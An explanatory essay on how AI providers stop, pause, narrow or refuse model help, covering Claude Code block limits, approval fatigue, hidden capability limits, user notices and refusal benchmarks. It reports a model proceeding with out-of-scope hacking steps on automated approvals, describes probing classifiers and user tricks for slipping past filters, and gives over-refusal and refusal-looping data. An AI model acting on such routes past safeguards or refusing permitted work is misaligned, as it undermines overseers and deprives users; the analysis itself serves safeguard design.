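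Agents can also stop and ask before they act. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to do this, for example before a purchase. In deliberately difficult tests in simulated workplaces, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra started with a lower rate of unintended outcomes, which fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, but its rate of data leaks was slightly higher with the policy (4.5%) than without it (4.3%). Asking first seems to help most with models that are otherwise careless, though operators can rely least on those models to ask.

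### Repeated blocks in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode pauses when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total, according to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026. Claude Code then goes back to asking the user for permission. The user can't change either limit.

This pauses automatic approval but leaves the agent's tools in place. It treats a single block as ordinary, since the agent can usually find a safer way, and a run of blocks as a sign that something is wrong. Often the classifier is at fault because it lacks information about the company's systems. The limit on total blocks catches agents that mix blocked actions with permitted ones. An agent that got every third action through would never have three blocks in a row, but it would reach 20 blocks after about 30 actions.

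After a pause, auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action in the prompt. Anthropic is stricter about permission given in conversation, where the user has to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers only that action. Users can't override some blocks by giving approval. To send company secrets to an outside site, for example, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

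When Claude Code runs by itself, such as in an overnight job, there may be nobody to ask. If it reaches the limit, the blocked action doesn't happen and Claude carries on with the rest of the run. This suits a task with independent parts, such as checking 60 separate files. It is risky when later steps depend on the blocked one, because an agent that couldn't back up a database might still go on to reorganise it.

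### Approval by habit

Many pauses end when a person clicks a button, so their value depends on whether that person reads the request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

In a controlled experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

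Adding the human check to the automatic one would hardly have helped. The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and testers rejected only six of those, so the two together would have caught 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects and risked nothing, so owners of real systems may be more careful. The study also supports a product decision that Anthropic was announcing at the time. But the decline over a session is what we would expect if permission requests wear people down as false alarms do.

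Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks altogether or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A system that pauses too often can therefore receive less supervision than one that rarely pauses.

People do push back when a question is worth reading, and users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A reviewer at the energy company should therefore get one question about the whole situation instead of "Allow write access?", which would probably get a yes. The reviewer could be told that the agent has changed 40 tariffs, that 20 remain, and that it appeared to start editing one customer's bank details, with that record open beside the text.

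The answer also has to come from a person. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran Astra through simulated hacking exercises that tempted it to attack systems outside its assignment. According to OpenAI's summary, the model often asked for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, it had recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated. If the software that controls the tool accepts approval only from a named person's account, a stray automatic reply can't reopen the pathway, however the model interprets it.

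### Pauses that nobody lifts

A pause can also fail because nobody responds to it. Suppose the agent stops at two in the morning, the alert goes to someone on holiday, and the bills go out with 20 customers on the wrong tariff. For those customers, the pause has the same effect as a refusal, even though nobody decided to refuse.

Inside OpenAI, the comparable monitor alerts staff who can stop the work. OpenAI can also send automatic alerts to a server that an outside business runs, but the business has to set them up and make someone responsible for answering them.

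Each pause should therefore have an owner, a deputy and a time limit, and the operator should decide in advance what happens when the time runs out. If the answer to a harmless-looking question is on hold, a weaker model can answer instead. A paused search tool might reopen automatically if there have been no new flags, much as OpenAI's account-wide checks lapsed. Permission to change or delete records should stay suspended, and the operator should end the task in an orderly way and list what the agent did and did not finish.

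Old pauses can also pile up. An agent that lost access to one folder in March and another in June may still lack both in December, even though the people who imposed the pauses have forgotten why. Its answers get worse, and users blame the model. If the operator regularly listed the active pauses, with the reason and owner for each, it could lift the ones it no longer needs and make the rest permanent.

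## When to refuse outright, end the session or suspend the account

A pause makes sense when the operator expects to reopen the pathway. The system should refuse outright when no amount of help is acceptable and a partial measure would only give the asker more time or information. If the asker persists, the system may have to end the conversation, and the provider may have to suspend the account.

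### When partial help is too much

The case for stopping at once is clearest when the harm would be severe and irreversible. If an agent is about to delete a hospital's only copy of its patient records, the system should block the command, because a short delay from a false alarm is much less harmful than losing the records.

Refusal also requires less evidence when the possible harm is more severe. In the earlier example, refusal became the best response once the chance of harm passed about 0.79%. If the full harm and the part that gets through the middle stage were both a hundred times greater, that threshold would be about 0.008%. A single flag, which implied a chance of about 0.19%, would then be more than enough to justify refusal.

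Some questions have no part that is safe to answer. Suppose someone describes a way of making a nerve agent and asks whether it would work. Even a one-word answer helps them, because "no" saves them a failed attempt and "yes" confirms that the method works. In the cost model, h/H, the share of the harm that a partial answer lets through, is then close to 1. If that share is 90%, a partial answer is worth using only if it is less than a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal, and hardly any partial answers meet that condition.

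Middle stages are for doubtful cases, and a user who says they want to poison a relative leaves little doubt. Even if half the people who write such messages are joking or working on a novel, the expected losses in the earlier example are 500 for full help, about 50 for the middle stage and 0.5 for refusal.

Repeated attempts can also get past a partial measure. In the earlier example, a one-in-ten chance of success on each try grew to 85% over 18 tries. If the provider suspends the account after three tries, the chance reaches only 27%, unless the person opens another account.

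### How far the stop should reach

A refusal is enough when only the request is the problem. Ending the conversation also removes the context from earlier turns, such as a role-play in which the model has already agreed to play an arms dealer, but it does little to stop someone who spreads a harmful task over several sessions.

Suspending an account applies across sessions, but it needs much better evidence because it blocks all use of the service and because false flags accumulate. The first check in the earlier example wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, so someone who sends 200 harmless requests a week gets one false flag on average. A provider that suspended accounts after three flags in a week would suspend about 8% of such users every week. If it counted only requests that the second check also flagged, the figure would fall to about one in 750,000.

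Those figures apply only if false flags are independent. A toxicologist's false flags come in clusters because the same work triggers them all. A person should therefore read the requests before the provider suspends the account.

### Explaining and auditing a stop

"This assistant doesn't help with explosives" is a complete policy that any user can understand. A staged policy also requires explaining how much help remains and when that changes.

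A full stop is also easier to audit. An auditor can review 200 blocked requests and 200 answered ones and decide whether the system should have answered each. With partial answers, the auditor also has to judge how much each one revealed, and experts may disagree about that.

But rules that are easy to audit can produce poor responses. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, discuss a California law that requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis lines and to report how they do so. They warn that such laws may encourage standard replies that are easy to defend legally but don't suit the user.

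### Bing's cap on turns

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. In long conversations it sometimes wandered off topic or became rude, so Microsoft introduced one of the bluntest stops in a major product, a cap on conversation length that applied regardless of topic. *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and the old conversation no longer affected the answers.

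The cap needed no classifier and no judgement about the user, so users could not get past it by arguing. It also cut off every harmless conversation that needed a sixth turn. Microsoft defended the limit by saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If a question and its reply count as two messages, 50 messages are 25 turns, so the 1% figure excludes conversations of six to 24 turns, which the cap would also have ended.

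Users complained on social media. About a week later, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. By June 1, the limits were 30 turns per session and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) uses the term "conversational drift" to describe how very long chats could become repetitive, unhelpful or wrong in tone. For harmful content, Bing had more selective measures than its five-turn cap on chats. After a flag, it could withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary web search. The cap was a reasonable stopgap for a fault Microsoft couldn't yet fix, but it would be a poor permanent defence for a restricted topic, since a user can easily ask a dangerous question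 within five turns.

### Claude's ability to end a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations, mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status but wanted to take easy precautions in case it did. In tests before launch, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to avoid harmful tasks and showed what the company called apparent distress when users sought harmful content. In simulated conversations, it tended to leave when given the option.

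Anthropic allowed Claude to end a conversation only if several attempts to redirect it had failed and there was no hope of a productive exchange, or if the user asked it to. Claude was not to do so when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. A writer for The Decoder tried to provoke Claude into ending a conversation, but it kept responding (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*).

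The user can't add to an ended conversation, but can edit an earlier message and continue from there. This lets a user continue a long project after one bad exchange. It also lets someone seeking restricted help return to the point just before the problem exchange and try different wording, so ending a conversation offers little protection against misuse.

### Blocks with no fallback

Requests stopped by Anthropic's block on extracting private reasoning, or by its biology block on Opus 5, are not passed to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives a cybersecurity example in which a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. With the default version of GPT-5.5, the system may block the chat and show a notice that it was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk, with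 suggestions to rephrase the request or apply for verified access.

If the model itself declines to write an exploit, it still offers to build a scanner that finds vulnerable versions or to write rules for spotting attacks in the logs, whereas a block leaves the same defender with nothing. A block suits a request where even the scanner would help an attacker, but the partial answer seems better for a flaw that is already public.

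### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to stop a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build the control into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it.

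The words "safe state" matter most for agents. A button that cut off the energy company's agent halfway through a customer's record would not leave it in a safe state, so the designer has to define a safe state for each task in advance. A stop button alone isn't enough, because the overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output.

Article 14 doesn't require a provider to end a chat when a restricted topic comes up, and an ordinary chat assistant usually falls outside the high-risk category. Article 14 also isn't in force yet. An amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new deadlines as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into products.

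### Abrupt stops in emotional conversations

A sudden refusal can hurt someone who has been confiding in the system. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people in the United States who used language models for mental-health support, along with 21 mental-health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had experienced a refusal while seeking support.

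In the survey, participants rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the midpoint of 4, but opinions within each group varied widely. Across both groups, people rated the short-term effects (3.49) as worse than the long-term ones (4.07).

The interviews help explain why some people rated refusals so badly. One user felt ashamed, and another said being refused was like losing a friend. A man who mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older was told to see a doctor, and began to worry about what would happen to the information he had disclosed. After ChatGPT refused another user, they continued the conversation with Gemini, another company's model.

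Users resented soft refusals too. One woman described them as stock phrases hidden inside paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation. She preferred hard refusals because she could at least tell when she had been refused. People in the survey described earlier rated partial answers well above bare refusals, but they were judging replies to single questions and had no long relationship with the chatbot to lose.

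The professionals mostly supported referring people to human care, because nobody can predict how someone in crisis will interpret a model's words. But one said giving only a crisis number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". Whether a referral helped also depended on the person's circumstances. One user, who lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, later decided ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. Another was wary of the US crisis line because a call could bring the police to the door.

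One professional said she asks suicidal clients whether they have a plan, the means to carry it out and any previous attempts, and each "yes" calls for a stronger response. A chatbot that goes straight from ordinary conversation to a refusal skips these questions.

This evidence shows how a refusal can hurt, but not how often it does. The study had few participants, and they chose to take part. The example refusals came mostly from news reports and Reddit posts, where people are more likely to describe bad experiences. The study also didn't compare people who received a refusal with similar people who received an answer.

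*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks at what happens when a model keeps refusing. The researchers generated 2,980 conversations in which a simulated user defended a behaviour, such as breaking goods in a shop and walking out. Another model then searched the conversations for breakdowns, including "refusal looping", in which the assistant repeats a rigid refusal while the user keeps talking.

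Looping occurred in 10% of conversations with GPT-4o, the most capable of the five models tested, and in as many as 62% with a small model trained for emotional support. In half of the conversations, the simulated user followed a script of rising anger. This raised GPT-4o's overall rate of breakdowns from 64% to 77%, but its rate of looping stayed at 10%, and looping fell to 54% with the emotional-support model. Looping therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the user's anger.

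Deng and colleagues argue for "repair rather than termination", meaning that after refusing, the assistant should acknowledge the user's view and offer a way forward. This is sensible, but their experiment can't show that repeated refusals make people angrier, because the script told the simulated user to escalate regardless of what the assistant wrote. The models they tested are also old, so the percentages are a poor guide to models in late 2026.

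### A firm but supportive refusal

A system can refuse a request completely and still help the person who made it. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) propose a refusal with four parts: a clear but supportive "no", a short step to calm the situation or help the person cope, a referral to suitable outside help, and a brief supportive closing. They based it on established methods such as psychological first aid and designed it for requests about suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drug use, weapons and violence.

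If a user asks how to injure a neighbour after a fight, a refusal of this kind might read:

> I won't help you hurt him, though I can see how angry you are. I think it would help to stay indoors tonight and not answer his messages until tomorrow. If you think you might go round there, you can call a crisis line or ask a friend to come and sit with you. You haven't done anything yet, and you can still choose not to.

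Barmina and colleagues wrote this structure into the system prompt of Qwen 3.5 27B, a mid-sized open model, and compared it with a prompt that said only "You are a helpful assistant". On 500 risky requests, the average score from a judge model rose from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100, and the share of replies with a referral rose from 65% to 95%. Part of this gain was inevitable, because the judge model gave credit for referrals and psychological techniques, and the new prompt included specific instructions to use them.

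The new prompt also made the model more cautious in general. In a separate test, the model refused 78.5% of unsafe requests, up from 63%, but it also refused 24% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, up from 12.4%.

Training the same behaviour into the model worked less well. The researchers' training set of about 7,000 examples relied on only 14 handwritten replies. The trained model refused nearly every risky request in the main test and nearly always added a referral, but its replies became less relevant. It sometimes treated a factual question as a crisis or mistook a victim for a perpetrator. In the separate test it refused only 15% of unsafe requests, apparently because it had learned to refuse only in the situations it was trained on.

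Nobody has tested whether these refusals leave people better off. Complaints in Tang and colleagues' interviews suggest that a supportive template can become as irritating as a blunt refusal once users recognise it. The referral and the calming step therefore need to fit what the person has written.

### Ways back

Every type of stop will affect some harmless users, so the provider needs to decide in advance how they can regain access. The best way to do this depends on what caused the stop.

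If the problem is in the conversation, such as drift or a flagged passage in an old file, starting a new conversation solves it in seconds. The user loses the earlier context unless the product allows branching, as Claude's does. A new conversation won't help if the system blocks the subject in every conversation.

A temporary restriction suits cases where suspicion rests on a pattern of requests, because it corrects false alarms without a review. OpenAI uses one when it suspends a user's access to its cybersecurity models for seven days. Harmless users and attackers both know how long the restriction can last, and an attacker may be happy to wait a week. Someone who has plainly tried to build a weapon shouldn't regain access just because time has passed.

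Users need a way to appeal a permanent ban. Anthropic's reversal rate is low, at about one ban for every 35 appeals. This may mean that most bans were correct, but it could also mean that reviewers tended to defer to the first decision. Anthropic could check by giving a sample of cases to reviewers who don't know the first decision. Providers also need a deadline for answering appeals, because a business that waits two months for a reply may have had to switch providers by then.

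Professionals who keep getting blocked in the same way need verified access, because appealing one block doesn't prevent the next. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could lead to a repair or an attack, and that earlier restrictions had hindered good-faith work. The company responded by taking into account who was making the request.

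By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had three levels of access. In the React example, the default version withheld the exploit, but a verified defender received it, along with a vulnerable server to try it on. When the defender then asked the model to run the exploit against a live website, it declined and offered to check systems the defender's organisation owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing, built the attack and ran it against a test server.

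Verification therefore raises the threshold for refusal but doesn't remove it. At the middle level, OpenAI still blocks requests for help stealing passwords, deploying malware or breaking into other people's systems. Verified accounts are also worth stealing, so from June 2026 the company required individual members using its most permissive models to turn on stronger account security.

Verified access works best for professions with credentials or an employer that the provider can check. A novelist who wants to write a plausible poisoning scene has neither and can only reword the request, as an attacker would.

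## Telling the user that a restriction is in force

People can reword a request, appeal or apply for verified access only if they know a restriction is in force. A provider may still prefer to say nothing, because a notice also informs attackers. In June 2026 Anthropic tried withholding notice of one of the restrictions on Claude Fable 5, but abandoned that approach within two days.

### The hidden limit on Fable 5

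Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Its system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards, described two kinds of restriction. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, the user would see a notice and get an answer from Opus 4.8. If the request was about building leading language models, Fable would answer but give deliberately weaker help, and this would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the original.

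It listed three methods: changing the prompt, shifting the model's internal activity while it runs, and retraining a small part of it. The targets included AI chip design and software for training models across many machines. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic also had non-commercial reasons. Its *System Card* (2026) says the company worries about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without equal safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026) reports that a spokesperson also cited national security. For example, Anthropic didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their chips.

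Objections began within hours. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) wrote as the developer of a small travel app who trains his own ranking model. He said that if Claude gave him bad advice, he couldn't tell whether Claude had made a mistake, the problem had no solution or a hidden limit had taken effect.

Goldman (2026) reported other reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

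Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy on June 10, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason. The system card's changelog records the new behaviour under June 11.

The revised card keeps one section about the hidden version. Early prototypes, which altered Claude's abilities while it worked, caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The version Anthropic launched did not increase that distress. But the prototypes show that a hidden limit can disrupt reasoning as well as make an answer less detailed. When that happens, the user gets muddled work and isn't told why.

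Anthropic gave up the secrecy but kept the restriction, so Howard's objection still applies. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Writing in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert had earlier accepted the visible filters and asked why AI research didn't have one too. He welcomed the change but said it didn't fully restore trust.

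### Probing and false alarms

Anthropic's defence was that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and cause very few false alarms.

The argument that notices help users find what triggered a restriction has some merit. Suppose a flagged message has 16 sentences, one of which triggers the classifier. If every flag produces a notice, the user can find that sentence in four attempts by rewording half of the sentences, checking whether the notice disappears, and repeating the process on the half that contains the trigger.

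If the limit is hidden, the asker has to detect it from the quality of the answers. Suppose the model normally solves the task in 80% of runs and the weakened model solves it in 50%. An asker who ran each wording 20 times would be right more than nine times in ten about whether it triggered the limit, so the same search would take about 80 attempts. That might deter a casual user, but not a company with the money to train a leading model. Ready would be worse off, because he has no reason to run a question 20 times unless he already suspects a limit.

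A visible restriction is easier to probe, so the provider has to flag more kinds of wording to compensate, including some that harmless people use. Anthropic warned that making the limit visible would mean more false alarms while it improved the classifiers. Users soon shared tips, perhaps as jokes. One said Fable would help with his research as long as he wrote "for safety reasons" every six words and never used the word "improve".

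thezvi accepts this reasoning but points out that it ignores people whose requests were never flagged. Once users know that a hidden limit exists, any odd answer about machine learning may look like sabotage. He suggests that doubts over 3% of requests would be much worse than a visible fallback on 0.3%.

Out of a million requests, those shares amount to 30,000 doubts and 3,000 visible fallbacks, compared with 300 hidden interventions at Anthropic's estimated rate. If a harmless user loses ten minutes to a visible fallback and an hour of fruitless debugging to a hidden intervention, the visible fallbacks waste 30,000 minutes in total and the hidden interventions waste 18,000. Adding the time lost to doubts makes the hidden version worse overall if each doubt wastes more than 24 seconds.

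The extra false alarms also seem to have been temporary. By September, Anthropic counted this check among those with few false alarms, though its documentation gives no rate. Charging for blocked requests also makes probing more expensive without hiding anything.

Hiding a restriction also makes mistakes harder to find, because users can't report a false alarm they don't know about. Anthropic uses reports from users to tune its classifiers.

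thezvi argues against the angrier critics that all AI models have limits users can't see, since training makes them avoid some subjects without notice. But those limits apply to everyone, so a customer can discover them by testing the model. A limit that takes effect only after a flag can leave the model's published scores unchanged while one customer gets worse answers.

In a note that borrows the title of Ready's post, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) believed that Anthropic had never before announced silent interventions of this kind. The company had already described adding instructions to Claude's prompt after a flag, which a user might not notice either. But those instructions were meant to prevent harmful output, whereas the Fable limit was meant to make the model's help less effective while the help still looked like its best effort.

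### What a notice should contain

A notice should tell the user what the system restricted, what still works, how long the restriction lasts, which model answered and how to object. Someone who knows only that "a safety limit applies" may abandon a project when one file caused the problem. Knowing the duration helps the user decide whether to wait, start a new conversation or find another tool, and knowing the model helps them decide how carefully to check the answer. If an agent runs into the restriction overnight, it should record the same facts with its results, because the person who reads them later won't have seen the notice.

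Suppose a vet uploads a trial report on a poultry virus and asks Fable 5.2 for a summary. The biology classifier flags the report, and Opus 5 answers instead. A notice that is too vague might read:

> Some features are limited for safety reasons. Please try again later.

An adequate one might read:

> Our biology check flagged the file poultry-trial.pdf. This can happen with ordinary research. Claude Opus 5 wrote the summary below and will answer the rest of this conversation unless you switch back to Fable. If you switch back while the file is still here, the check may flag it again. Fable works as usual in your other conversations. You can report a mistake by selecting "Wrongly flagged". This will help us correct the check, but it won't change this answer.

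The vague notice gives bad advice, because waiting won't help while the file remains in the conversation. It also lets the vet assume Fable wrote the summary. The adequate notice reveals that the file caused the flag, but anyone could discover that by removing the file and asking again.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell people

The notices that users see differ from the codes that developers' software receives. OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* reproduces a security researcher's complaint, which includes the notice that Claude Code showed in June 2026. The table compares that notice with OpenAI's notices from the same month and with the signals in both companies' APIs.

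| | Claude Code notice | Anthropic's API | Codex notices | OpenAI's API error codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system restricted | "Something in this session" | One of five categories, or none | This request or its answer, with no subject | Access to cybersecurity-capable models, or one end user |
| What still works | Opus 4.8 | The fallback model, if the developer enabled one | Sometimes a faster model | Not in the code |
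| Which model answered | Opus 4.8 | Named in the response | The user chooses any replacement | No replacement answers |
| How to object | A feedback command | A separate appeal form | A thumbs-down button or a message to support | Not in the code |

None of them says how long the restriction lasts. Anthropic is clearest about which model answered, but its June notice didn't name the subject or the part of the session that caused the flag. A user whose agent had just read 30 web pages would not have known where to look for the cause.

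Anthropic's API is more specific and names the category of the flag, with a general category for other harms. It also returns a sentence of explanation, though the example in the documentation, that the request "could enable cyber harm", adds little to the category `cyber`. When a refusal fits no named category, both the category and the explanation are empty. Anthropic says this is normal and permanent, so a developer needs a user message that makes sense without a reason.

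OpenAI's newer wording in Codex is less informative than the wording it replaces. Some older versions referred to "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" in the user's conversations, which identified the subject and showed that the problem was a pattern. The newer notice reads "this request requires additional safety checks". This can mislead users when the checks cover the whole account, because they may waste time rewording a question that had nothing to do with the flag.

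The notice also leaves out the reassurance in OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that the notice isn't a finding of a violation.

Contesting a block with OpenAI also takes some effort. Users who are repeatedly blocked by mistake have to send support the exact message, the model, the product, the time and time zone, a description of the task and, where available, a request ID. The system already has most of this information, so the notice could include a single reference number that lets support look it up.

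OpenAI's API returns the code `cyber_policy` when OpenAI temporarily withdraws access after suspicious activity. The error "identifier blocked" means OpenAI has blocked one end user. The two errors need different messages because only the first restriction is temporary. OpenAI suggests that developers show a loading symbol when it delays an answer to check it. This is enough for a short wait, but if the answer fails the check, no text appears and the developer has to explain why.

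Codes reach the developer, not the person using the product. If a developer turns on fallback and never displays the name of the model that answered, the restriction is hidden from users even though Anthropic has disclosed it. Providers could reduce this risk by supplying a short notice and requiring developers to display it whenever the model changes.

### How much of the reason to give

The provider can always tell the user that a restriction exists, but it has to be more careful about giving the reason. It can usually name the subject safely. Naming "cybersecurity", for example, helps a harmless user see which part of their work to look at and gives almost no new information to someone who has just asked for malware.

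It is also reasonable in most cases to tell the user whether the flag came from the latest message, a file or the account's recent history, since each calls for a different response. When the flag comes from linked requests, though, the notice should refer to the pattern as a whole, so that it doesn't single out the piece that completes the harmful combination.

The provider should withhold the classifier's score as well as the words that triggered the classifier. A score is especially useful to an attacker because it shows which failed attempts came closer to passing. If one rewording lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.81, the attacker knows to try more changes of that kind. From a plain block, the attacker learns only that the wording is still over the threshold.

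Advising users on how to reword a request is harder to do safely. OpenAI tells users whose requests are permitted to narrow the scope, focus on defence or prevention, and omit unnecessary exploit details or laboratory procedures. It adds that changing the wording doesn't change whether a request is allowed. This advice is safe if a narrower request gets a narrower answer, but if the system responds mainly to words such as "defensive", attackers can use the advice to learn what to type.

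Disclosing some reasons for a restriction gives an attacker no useful information. When OpenAI withdraws Daybreak access because a user's plan or security settings no longer qualify, it sends a notice identifying the requirement that changed, and the user can correct the problem and reapply. Companies should also fully explain limits that protect their commercial interests, since customers need to know whether they can build their product on the model.

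For dangerous subjects, the provider can explain a restriction in more detail to verified users. It could tell a laboratory with approved access which passage of its protocol caused a flag, but tell an anonymous user only that the subject was biology. Even when the provider suspects a serious crime, it can refuse openly without revealing that it is investigating the account.

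## Testing the stages and tuning their thresholds

Users who know about a restriction can report false alarms, but users who wanted a harmful answer won't report getting one, so the provider has to look for those answers itself. It also needs to measure false alarms and missed harmful answers separately, because a change that reduces one often increases the other.

### What to measure at each stage

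Four measures cover most of what matters. Harmful help that gets through is how far an attacker gets before giving up, counting all the answers together. Usefulness lost is how much worse a harmless user's result is than it would have been with full help. Time to recover runs from the start of the restriction until the user has the result or regains the lost ability. The fourth measure is how often people leave or reword their request. In practice, each stage needs its own version of these:

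| Stage | Harmful help that gets through | Usefulness lost on harmless requests | Recovery, leaving and rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Answers that cross the limit anyway | Permitted requests that the model now declines | Whether the user continues with the permitted part |
| Hold on one response | Harmful answers that the check releases | Waiting time, and harmless answers that never appear | How many users leave before the answer arrives |
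| Narrowing | Steps towards the harmful goal that the answer supplies | The part of the task that the user can't finish | How often users ask again for the missing part |
| Fallback | The weaker model's help, plus any text from the stronger one | The gap between the two models on the same request | Time until the user is back on the stronger model |
| Limit on linkage | What someone can work out from all the answers | Tasks that fail because the sources stay separate | Time spent on repeating context or getting permission |
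| Pause of one pathway | The same result by another route | Work that the agent leaves unfinished | Time until someone lifts the pause |
| Refusal or termination | Success after rewording or in a new session | The whole answer, or the whole run | How many users never get an answer |

The provider should report the share of users who have recovered after, say, ten minutes, an hour and a day, because an average time to recover leaves out the people who never do. Suppose that under one system half the users get an answer after two minutes and the rest give up, while under another 90% get an answer after five minutes. The first system would have the better average even though fewer of its users recovered.

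A nurse who rewords a question about overdoses and an attacker who rewords a request to test the classifier produce similar logs, so a reviewer has to read a sample to tell them apart. People also leave conversations because they have what they came for, so the useful figure is how many more leave after a restriction than after a similar request that the system didn't flag.

### Why one refusal rate misleads

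*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a refusal rate can rank systems. It tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design, in sets of three. Each set kept the task the same but changed the target from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. The table gives results for five of the models. Youden's J is the refusal rate for the most dangerous targets minus the rate for human proteins, so a model that refuses everything scores zero.

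| Model | Refusals, all prompts | Refusals, human proteins | Refusals, most dangerous targets | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |

Kimi K2.6 refused most often but hardly distinguished dangerous targets from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often and distinguished them best. Refusals for human proteins more than doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression, since the older model already refused every prompt about the most dangerous targets. For the same reason, the test couldn't have detected an improvement against better-disguised attacks.

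A weakness of J is that someone has to decide what the system should refuse. One prompt in the most dangerous group asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be the start of an antidote. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that explicitly sought harm, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96% of those. When these prompts are used as the dangerous group, Gemini's J rises from 0.13 to 0.92, while Kimi's stays below 0.1.

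The bigger difficulty in testing staged systems is scoring replies that fall between an answer and a refusal. Gemini gave partial help on 64% of the prompts about the most dangerous targets, and a refusal rate counts those replies the same as full answers. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of these prompts but gave partial help on at least a tenth. The judges found a safety reason for holding back in only about a third of those partial answers, so a partial answer isn't always a deliberate restriction.

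Fallback makes the refusal rate almost arbitrary, because when the strong model's classifier blocks a question and a weaker model answers it, a tester could record either a refusal or an answer. The rate also depends on how the tester reaches the model. In Weidener and colleagues' main test, 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models cited safety policy, which suggests a filter with a few standard messages. The researchers therefore treat the result as a measurement of Anthropic's whole service, including any filters, rather than of the models alone.

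A version of J can compare stages if it uses amounts instead of counts. It is the share of harmful help that a stage removes minus the share of usefulness that harmless users lose, which equals 1 minus the sum in the earlier cost model. A stage that removes 90% of the harmful help and 20% of the usefulness to harmless users scores 0.7, however it does so.

### Testing whole conversations

Many tests send one prompt and grade one reply. MLCommons, an industry consortium, acknowledges that its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* uses artificial prompts and doesn't test sustained interactions.

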